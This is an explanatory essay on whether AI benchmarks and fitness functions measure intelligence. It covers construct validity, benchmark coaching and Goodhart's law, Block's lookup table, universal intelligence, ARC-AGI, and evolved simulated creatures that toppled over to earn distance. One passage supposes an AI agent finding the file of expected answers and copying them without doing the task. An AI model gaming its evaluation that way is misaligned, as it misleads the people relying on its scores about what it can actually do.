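# Do fitness measures in AI experiments measure intelligence, and what happens when researchers optimise their own success criteria?

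## What is a fitness measure, and what would make it a measure of intelligence?

A fitness measure is any number used in an AI experiment to judge whether one system is better than another. Examples include the percentage of exam questions that a language model answers correctly and the distance that a simulated robot covers before it falls over. Researchers use these numbers to decide which version of a system to keep and which method to publish. They often also treat the numbers as evidence of something broader, such as reasoning or intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on what the number originally measured and on what people have since done to raise it.

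### Fitness functions, benchmarks and leaderboards

The word "fitness" comes from evolutionary computing, a family of problem-solving methods that Eiben and Schoenauer trace back to the 1950s in *Evolutionary Computing* (2005). The programmer starts with a population of random candidate solutions, and a formula called the fitness function gives each one a score. The algorithm picks mostly high scorers as parents, makes new candidates by combining two parents or randomly altering one, scores the offspring, and chooses the next generation from the old and new candidates. Genetic algorithms are one branch of the family. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020) gives a small example in which each candidate is a string of three binary digits and fitness depends on how close the string is to 1 1 1. If the score is the number of ones, then 1 0 1 gets two points and 0 0 1 gets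 one, so 1 0 1 is more likely to leave offspring.

Eiben and Schoenauer point out that the fitness function is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem. This does no harm with three-digit strings, because 1 1 1 is the whole goal. But if an engineer wants a robot that walks well and scores candidates by the distance they cover in ten seconds, the algorithm has no information about walking well except that distance.

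Most AI research today compares systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, as its simple case. The task is to name the digit, and the score is accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

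A program could get a perfect score by storing every image with its label, but it would be useless on new handwritten digits. Benchmark makers therefore split the data into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025) explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that developers may do anything they like with the training set, and that the test set is used to rank the results. Suppose there are 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for testing. A program that has merely memorised the 800 will label all of them correctly, but only about one in ten of the 200, the same as if it had guessed among the ten digits.

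A leaderboard is a public ranking by such scores. If model A labels 190 of the 200 test images correctly, model B 184 and model C 171, the leaderboard ranks them in that order. Real leaderboards are much bigger. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied a leaderboard operated by Artificial Analysis that listed 548 model configurations on 6 July 2026, all run under the same set-up. Organisations consult such rankings when deciding what to buy.

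### From a score to an ability

What follows from a benchmark score taken alone is rather little, and Freiesleben and Zezulka make the limits exact. For a model f and a test set of n items, the score is the average error

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item (an image, say), yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What researchers would like to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over an endless supply of new items from the same source. The average error is a fair estimate of the expected error under three conditions: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. A developer who meets all three knows how well the model will read more digits of the MNIST kind. Any claim about vision in general, let alone intelligence, needs further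 assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I: the measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. Most arguments over benchmarks are arguments over A.

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called an attribute that psychologists postulate in people, and expect test performance to reflect, a construct. Anxiety, intelligence and reasoning ability are all constructs, and nobody can observe them the way one can count correct answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct the tester says it measures. Some benchmark makers avoid making claims about constructs. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for example, presents its scores as a record of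 observed performance and makes no claim to underlying competence.

### Kinds of evidence for validity

Suppose a laboratory builds a "reasoning" test for language models from 200 number sequences, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and the model has to give the next number in each.

Content validity concerns whether a test's questions cover the construct it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual worry, that a test may cover only the part of a construct that is easy to measure. Continuing a sequence is inductive reasoning, but the imagined test has no syllogisms or planning problems. Its content validity as a test of reasoning is therefore low, even if its sequence questions are good.

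To check convergent validity, the laboratory would see whether models that do well on the sequences also do well on tests of related abilities, such as a separate reasoning test or a test of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Discriminant validity requires that scores on the sequences not correlate with scores on tests of something else. If the sequences ranked fifty models in almost the same order as a quiz about capital cities, the laboratory might have measured how much text each model had absorbed.

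A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, imagines a buyer who chooses a language model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. The choice is sound only if higher-scoring models are better with tax forms. But the outcome also has to be measured, and that measurement may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe a case in which a psychiatrist's rating was supposed to be the standard for judging a test. The psychiatrist had rated the patient "rigid" partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Reasoning has no agreed outcome to check scores against, and psychologists developed construct validity for such cases.

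These checks show the degree to which a test measures something, and Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to state that degree. They used an invented creativity test to show how to estimate its upper and lower limits, and the same arithmetic works for the sequences. If reasoning is defined as independent of factual knowledge, and the test correlates 0.40 with a knowledge quiz, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with reasoning. If the test also correlates 0.60 with another relevant but imperfect reasoning task, that suggests at least 0.60², or 36%, of the variation does reflect reasoning. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%, and only more studies can narrow that range.

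The checks can also contradict one another. Zhu studied 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work, and asked whether those four measure anything distinct from the rest. A structural test indicated that they do not, because they form no separate factor (a statistical dimension distinct from what all twelve share). Yet when Zhu hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors predicted better than one general index. The advantage was modest, reversed under another family of prediction methods, and also appeared in the eight remaining benchmarks. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should name the test that supports the claim.

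A test's validity depends on who or what takes it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that a test with high construct validity for people may lose it when the subject is an AI system. For example, a language model's training data may contain the questions from an established IQ test, in which case, as Freiesleben notes, the test may measure memory for answers.

### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

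Nearly all the evidence so far consists of correlations, and test theorists disagree about whether correlations are central to validity. Freiesleben compares three accounts of validity as they apply to language models.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) puts forward a causal account, on which a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The laboratory with the number sequences would have to show that reasoning exists inside a model and that more of it produces a higher score. Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally, is the natural place to look for it. Freiesleben finds the results too narrow so far, because researchers have identified mechanisms for facts about Paris and for addition, but nothing that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. A strict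 defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then speak of measuring AI capabilities. Freiesleben thinks that goes too far, since people find the vocabulary useful for describing and predicting what models do, whether or not it names anything inside them.

The inferential account treats validity as a property of how test scores are interpreted, rather than of the test itself. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), held that this includes the actions people base on the scores. An AI tester therefore states a claim, lists its assumptions, collects evidence for and against each one, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka do this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drop the claim that error rates on ImageNet hold for image classification in general, but keep the weaker claim that models which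 rank higher on it tend to rank higher on other image tasks. Practical consequences also matter. Machine-learned weather models can lead a forecasting benchmark while producing blurred long-range forecasts, and common scoring rules penalise missed storms too lightly, so a high rank does not settle whether an energy company should rely on the model. Freiesleben objects that the inferential account presupposes a construct and does little to explain what reasoning is.

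Cronbach and Meehl fill that gap with a nomological network, a web of laws connecting constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the web. Their example is temperature. People first checked thermometers against the feeling of hot and cold. The mercury proved more regular than the feeling, a theory of heat then explained why, and people now trust the thermometer over touch. Freiesleben would have AI researchers draw such a network before they write any questions, starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities. They would validate a separate test for each narrow task, calculate a reasoning score as a weighted average of several test scores, and check whether it rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts.

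Borsboom objects that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben answers that if a causal structure does exist, it will produce the right correlations, so a test that lacks them fails on either account. That seems correct, but a more awkward problem is that the map describes how abilities relate in people. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Such a result could mean that the test is bad or that abilities fit together differently in machines. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. That is a sensible working rule, though it will sometimes lead researchers to blame a good test.

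How much of this a tester needs depends on the claim. The buyer with the tax forms needs only evidence about tax forms. Someone who claims that a model is intelligent needs at least the network and, by Borsboom's standard, a mechanism too.

### Poor measures and spoiled measures

A score can fail to reflect the intended ability from the start, even if nobody manipulates it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found a likely case in BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that just reasons badly. BBQ accuracy ranked models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do, with an average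 correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This gives strong reason to suspect, but does not prove, that BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of a general ability that may influence scores on most benchmarks, and the bias tests agree poorly with one another.

A spoiled measure tracked the ability until somebody worked to raise the score. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, distinguish two effects of coaching. If pupils' schoolwork improves along with their test scores, the test has worked, but if only the scores rise, it is a poor guide to intellectual functioning. Messick describes a related case, in which readers score too high on a comprehension test because they already know the passage. Hardt applies the point to AI in an article with the same title as the book, from the Max Planck Institute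 for Intelligent Systems, noting that the worse of two language models may have been better prepared for the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) concludes that two models with similar scores may deserve quite different degrees of trust. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target, is about spoiling.

The distinction between a test that measures the wrong thing and one that coaching has spoiled is not perfectly sharp, since a test that coaching can spoil had a weakness all along. But the two faults need different repairs. New questions of the same kind may fix a test whose old questions have leaked, but not one that measured the wrong thing from the start. A strong correlation in a validity study done before coaching began is also poor evidence about scores obtained afterwards.

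Raising a score need not involve any intention to cheat, or any person. A search algorithm does it automatically. If the engineer's robots earn fitness by distance alone, evolution may favour a very tall body that topples forward rather than one that walks. A researcher can raise a score by trying many settings and keeping whichever gives the best test result. Companies have commercial reasons to raise theirs, and Hardt observes that technology executives now recite to shareholders their scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A whole field can do it when thousands of people reuse one test set for years and each builds on whatever scored well before, so that new models are no longer independent of the test data. The AI system under test can also raise its own score. For example, an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor,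 might find the file of expected answers and copy them without doing the task.

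## How has machine intelligence been defined so that it can be scored?

Philosophers have long discussed a machine that passes any test of behaviour using only stored answers, an extreme version of the agent that copies its answers from a file. Anyone who defines machine intelligence so that it can be scored has to decide what score such a machine should get.

### The Turing test and the lookup table

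Alan Turing thought intelligence too hard to define directly, so in 1950 he proposed a test. Judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with a person. If they cannot tell the two apart, they should accept that the computer is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collect the usual complaints about the Turing test. A machine can fail by performing too well, so its makers have to teach it to make typing and arithmetic mistakes. The result also depends on the judges. One judge mistook a human contestant for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The test gives only a pass or a fail, so it can't rank two machines that both fail. There is also no agreed pass mark. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, note that some people declared the test passed when a chatbot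 fooled its judges 40% of the time.

Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine with no intelligence at all could pass the test. The machine would have a table listing every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply beside each one. It would find the conversation so far and print the reply. Nobody could build it, because if every message has ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possible messages and 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of three, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block needs only the logical possibility of the table to show that passing the test and being intelligent are different things. His argument applies to every test based only on behaviour.

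The philosopher and statistician would rule out a table by requiring the machine to also hold a compressed representation of its subject, which a table lacks. Legg and Hutter credit this idea to Dowe, but they themselves do not care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it solves a huge range of problems. They respond in the same way to John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a system that answers correctly without understanding anything. In their view, understanding counts only as far as it affects performance.

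Block gives too little attention to the size of the table. No table could cover long, unscripted conversation, so a real machine that manages one must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. But a machine could pass a benchmark of 200 fixed questions by lookup, because the answers fit on a sheet of paper. Block's objection is therefore a practical worry for short public tests and mostly a conceptual one for open-ended tests.

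### Two networks that draw the same skull

Block's table is imaginary, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real networks that behave alike but work very differently inside. It starts with Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. The site set no target, and one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

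Kumar and colleagues then took a network with an equivalent layout, gave it random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result looks the same as the original skull.

Because the inputs are only pixel positions, one can draw what each internal unit responds to. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until the output layer, and the twelve layers before it hold a patchwork of irregular shapes. When the researchers changed one weight at a time, a single change in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the picture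 in ways that were not meaningful.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one fact, such as the symmetry of skulls, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one piece disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this condition, in large models as well as small ones.

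The two networks match on every input across the whole picture, so a larger or cleaner test of the same kind would not separate them. But they respond very differently to alteration, and if that makes one of them slower to learn a second skull, a test of learning would show it. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that a score on one task shows how well a network can learn the next, though it might still be possible to score that ability directly.

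It shows much less about large models. Each network draws a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues offer the skull as an analogy. Their direct evidence about large models is a set of scattered inconsistencies. GPT-3, for example, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that the model now has one procedure for adding things up or that better coverage hides the old fractures. It is impossible to tell which from the outputs alone.

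Later work suggests that ordinary training does not always have this effect. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its other weights and retrained it by gradient methods. Some of the internal symmetry came back. They also replaced judgement by eye with a score, the share of weights that can each be changed slightly while a vision-language model still identifies the same object in the picture. Trained networks shrunk by three standard methods scored zero. Removing units that duplicated one another instead raised the score to as much as 0.18 for the skull and 0.28 for a butterfly, but only at suitable depths. The breeder may matter too. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) had AI models do the choosing on a rebuilt Picbreeder. A skull they bred had less fractured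 internals than gradient-trained networks but lacked the neat controls for eyes and mouth.

The best evidence that internal order affects learning comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?* They trained a network on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with finitely many problems, and added a second network that tried to compress the first one's internal activity. The first network had to solve the problems while keeping its activity easy to compress. Comparing medians over eight runs, it needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to reach 99% accuracy on withheld problems as a network with only the usual regularisation. Two networks with the same final score can therefore differ greatly in how much training they needed. However, the experiment covers only the first task a network learns, so it provides little evidence of how well the network would adapt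 to a second.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that ignores internals altogether and applies to any agent, from a trivial program to a superhuman machine. They began from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of it into mathematics. The result is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

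where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The agent, π, is any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. An environment, μ, receives the action and returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the reward is the money won.

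V(μ,π) is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ. Suppose a correct guess in the coin game earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, for a maximum total of 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one head" is right half the time and has V = 0.5, while one that always guesses "two heads" is right a quarter of the time and has V = 0.25.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an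 IQ test. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents that make the simpler guess.

This example of how the sum works uses three environments: the coin game, a game that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, and chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and a real program for chess would be far longer than ten bits.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Learner with memory |
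|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alternation | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.0625 | 0.075 |

The learner with memory scores 0.4 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.075. It beats the simple learner because it can relate its current action to the previous one. The chess program comes last despite playing perfectly, since chess carries so little weight. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that a table-based learner that picks up basic regularities should outrank IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997.

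The full sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition and suggest that a practical test could sample environments and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness took up that problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and described it as "not straightforward". A related measure, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, already has usable questions. In one, the test-taker has to find the missing letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ (the answer is g, because two sequences alternate). Each question has a computed complexity and must have one answer that is much simpler than its rivals. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the person or program taking the test only watches a pattern and never has to act on an environment.

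### A ranking that depends on the measuring machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter's definition uses the language of a "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. A few extra bits hardly matter for long strings, but K is an exponent in this definition, so a change of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

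Suppose a second reference machine has chess built in as a one-bit command, while the coin game takes six bits and alternation takes eight. Each complexity in the table changes by at most nine bits. The chess program now scores 0.5, and the learner with memory scores about 0.009. The ranking has reversed, although all three agents behave as before.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how large the effect could be without that restriction. Their test case was AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible Υ when it and the measure use the same reference machine.

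Leike and Hutter define an environment that never gives a reward if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose first, and always gives the maximum reward after any other first action. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that chooses a different first action scores at least 0.999. They also prove the converse result that, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

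These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Markus Müller had earlier tried to single out a machine by how easily different machines can simulate one another, but this failed because the calculation has no stable solution. So a claim that one agent has more universal intelligence than another is incomplete without specifying the machine. A ranking that held across many simple machines would still mean something, but the formula alone does not give an objective scale.

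Leike and Hutter also use a table like Block's in a proof. They show that an ordinary program can get as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period and then doing anything at all. The table can be finite because later rewards count for so little.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. Without Occam's razor, giving the coin game more weight than chess needs another justification.

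### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects that the previous definitions score what an agent can do and not what it needed in order to learn it. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of prior knowledge, experience and how far new situations differ from earlier ones. Two programs that both win 90% of their games at a new board game are equally skilled. If they started with the same knowledge, but one needed 50 practice games and the other five million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

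Chollet argues that a developer can give a system skill without making it more intelligent, by supplying either prior knowledge or data. An engineer who studies an IQ puzzle and writes a program to solve it has shown intelligence, but the program only records the result. For data, Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. Given unlimited practice data, this system could master any video game, and more data would raise its score without making it better at anything else.

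That system is close to Block's lookup table, and Chollet's definition counts the contents of both against them. The table converses perfectly, but it acquired no skill because it started with every reply it would ever need.

Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Psychologists had once hoped that building a chess champion would explain human thought, since people use planning, memory and learning to play chess, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess without most of these abilities.

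Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about universality. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He concludes that human intelligence is general only within a range of tasks, just as a fit person can climb mountains and swim but could not survive on Venus. A tester must therefore choose a range, and Chollet thinks the sensible choice is the things people do. Legg and Hutter would call that a bias towards humans, but their own measure also requires a choice, that of the reference machine, and Chollet's choice is easier for anyone to see.

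A second disagreement concerns resources. Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition, arguing that nobody would think a rat with human-level abilities cleverer than a human because its brain was smaller. An agent that learns quickly from data does, however, earn more reward on their measure. The priors and experience in Chollet's definition likewise concern knowledge and data, and don't directly measure electricity or money. This distinction matters when people interpret results on his test.

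### The ARC-AGI tests

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, was Chollet's attempt to turn the definition into a benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every blue shape might slide to the right-hand edge. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid to produce the correct output.

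The format is meant to limit both ways of gaining skill. A handful of examples gives little experience of any one rule, and a memorised solution helps little because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out that a fair comparison with people also requires Chollet to state the core knowledge people bring to the puzzles.

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, was hard for AI systems for several years. In December 2024 Chollet announced on the ARC Prize website that OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, had scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. By September 2026, scores were close to their ceiling, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

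That success led to two new versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to infer. ARC-AGI-3 is a larger change, because it puts the solver in a small interactive game without instructions, where it has to act to discover what the game rewards. This brings the test closer to Legg and Hutter's setting, in which the agent influences what it sees next, and addresses their complaint about tests that only require watching.

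According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, the strongest approaches combined program synthesis (searching for a short program that reproduces the examples) with adaptation to each puzzle while solving it. In the survey's assessment, these systems still did not generalise reliably from one version of ARC to another. It also reports that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, equivalent to the difference between spending ten cents and a hundred dollars on the same puzzle.

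The survey treats this gap as support for Chollet's definition. The gap does show that accuracy leaves out something important, but cost per puzzle measures the computing used while solving, whereas his definition counts prior knowledge and earlier experience against a system. A developer could train a model on millions of artificial grid puzzles, and it could then solve the real ones with little computing. That system would look efficient on a chart of cost against accuracy, even though much of its skill came from its training data. To score it by Chollet's definition, a tester would need to account for everything the model learned beforehand, and nobody has a way to express that as one number for a model trained on much of the internet.

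The designers have not treated a high score as proof of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* describes ARC as a work in progress, and when o3 produced its result, Chollet wrote that passing the test did not mean achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). The near-perfect scores on the first version still show that machines can infer many unfamiliar rules from a few examples, which is much more than recall, but they are weaker evidence about efficiency.

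*PotARCin* raises a further doubt, that even within one puzzle a solver may produce the right grid without having learned a rule it can reuse. It proposes testing whether the solver can apply the inferred rule to closely related cases. In the example with the blue shapes, a tester could change the size of the grid or the number of shapes and see whether the solver still slides them to the edge. This is the same worry as with the two skulls, but here a tester can investigate it without looking inside the network.

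### Counting failures before success

Zhan and colleagues propose a measure called the Survival Game, modelled on natural selection. A species facing a new danger survives if some member finds a solution before the population runs out. By analogy, they let a system keep trying a task until it succeeds and count the failures. The fewer the failures, the more intelligent they consider the system at that task.

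The failure count can distinguish between systems with the same accuracy. Suppose two programs each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly at the first attempt. On each of the other ten, program A succeeds at its second attempt and program B after 1,000 failures. Both have 90% accuracy, but A averages 0.1 failures per question and B averages 100, a large difference for someone who has to check every attempt.

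Zhan and colleagues define three levels by the average of X and its variance, or how widely X varies. At the Limited level, the average is infinite. At the Capable level, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the system usually finds a solution but occasionally fails for an enormous number of attempts. At the Autonomous level, both are finite, and the system can find solutions reliably without supervision.

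To apply this, they measure how quickly long runs of failure become rare. If the probability of x failures falls in proportion to x^(−α), the average number of failures depends on the sum of x · x^(−α) = x^(1−α) over all x, and this sum is finite only if α is greater than 2. The variance depends on the sum of x² · x^(−α), which is finite only if α is greater than 3, so the boundaries between the levels are 2 and 3. Most of the image, search, recommendation and language systems they tested were Limited, and code models were close to Capable. Extending the trend in model size, they estimate that a model would need 10²⁶ parameters to be Autonomous on general language tasks, and that hardware would take 70 years to support one.

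The weak point is how Zhan and colleagues count failures. In most of the experiments, they count how many possible answers the model ranks above one reference answer, rather than having a system try repeatedly until it succeeds. For writing, the reference is the next word that a human author used, so a model that would have chosen an equally good word is still given failures. They defend this by assuming that the number of failures before one particular answer is proportional to the number before any acceptable answer, but say of this assumption, "We have not verified its correctness".

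Some results suggest that the assumption is wrong. The same language models are far from Capable on primary-school arithmetic but close to it on competition mathematics. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as a real difference between human and machine intelligence. A simpler explanation is that the reference answer to a primary-school problem is a bare number, which the model has to produce without writing out any steps first, while a competition solution is a long text with many words that are easy to predict from the preceding ones.

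Zhan and colleagues also use "infinite" loosely, and say they treat any number of failures near that of exhaustive search as infinite. That may be reasonable when there are billions of possibilities, but it means little for handwritten digits, which have only ten possible labels. A system that never repeats a guess can fail at most nine times, and blind guessing would average 4.5 failures.

The projection to 10²⁶ parameters deserves the least confidence. It extends a straight line from models of up to 72 billion parameters by about fifteen orders of magnitude, and on several tasks the measured points were already bending away from the line. It also assumes that only size changes, although Zhan and colleagues observe that newer models tend to do better than older ones. The basic idea is sound where each attempt can be checked, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. A tester could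 then count real failures without the assumption about reference answers.

### Could any such test succeed?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible and that the search for a test of general machine intelligence is bound to end with the machines failing. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to a new situation without preparation. In their view, this ability arises from complex systems, namely human beings in their natural and social surroundings, which mathematics can describe only in part. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so without an adequate model of these systems there is no algorithm for a computer to run.

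Their formal argument uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average over many individuals. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two can differ. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round and reaches about 130 times the starting amount after 100 rounds, but a few enormous winners account for this high average. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses is left with about 0.5% of the original stake, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005.

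Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic and keeps changing, so new data never come from quite the same source as the test data. On their view, a good test score therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on new data.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, which Freiesleben and Zezulka also make conditional on the source staying the same. But a system without that guarantee will not necessarily fail. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a short program can calculate both averages. They accept that such simple cases do not carry over to real complex systems, so their argument depends on the claim that nobody can ever obtain an adequate model of those systems. That claim would be decisive if an intelligent machine had to reproduce a human brain. A machine that only has to respond well to new situations may not need to, just as Deep Blue did not need a model of how its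 opponent's brain worked.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests using constantly renewed material, withheld from training, will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this already looks false in 2026. ARC-AGI-1 uses hidden puzzles whose rules the solver has to infer on the spot, and the best systems solve nearly all of them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves report that leading models solved about 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that includes private code, when it first appeared. That was far below the models' scores on an older public test, but the new problems were also harder, and a system that could not handle unfamiliar material at all should have scored close to zero.

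A defender of this prediction could reply that grid puzzles and programming problems still resemble the models' training data, and so aren't really novel. This may be true, and the weak transfer between versions of ARC gives it some support. But the defender must say in advance which test would be novel enough, because if every test a machine passes is afterwards judged too familiar, the prediction can never fail. Landgrebe and Smith are more careful about what a flawed benchmark implies, conceding that it cannot show that a capability is absent, only that the benchmark cannot establish that it is present.

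## Why does selecting for a score pull it away from what it stands for?

In work he published in 1994, Karl Sims bred creatures that covered ground by being tall and toppling forward. Researchers who use evolutionary algorithms have traded similar stories for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them from the people involved.

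### High scores from falling over

Sims evolved the bodies and control networks of simulated creatures built from connected blocks. A creature's fitness was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or a snake-like motion, but the population became tall and rigid. A tall creature starts with a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls, and some creatures somersaulted to keep their speed up. Sims fixed this by letting each creature use up that energy before he started rewarding motion.

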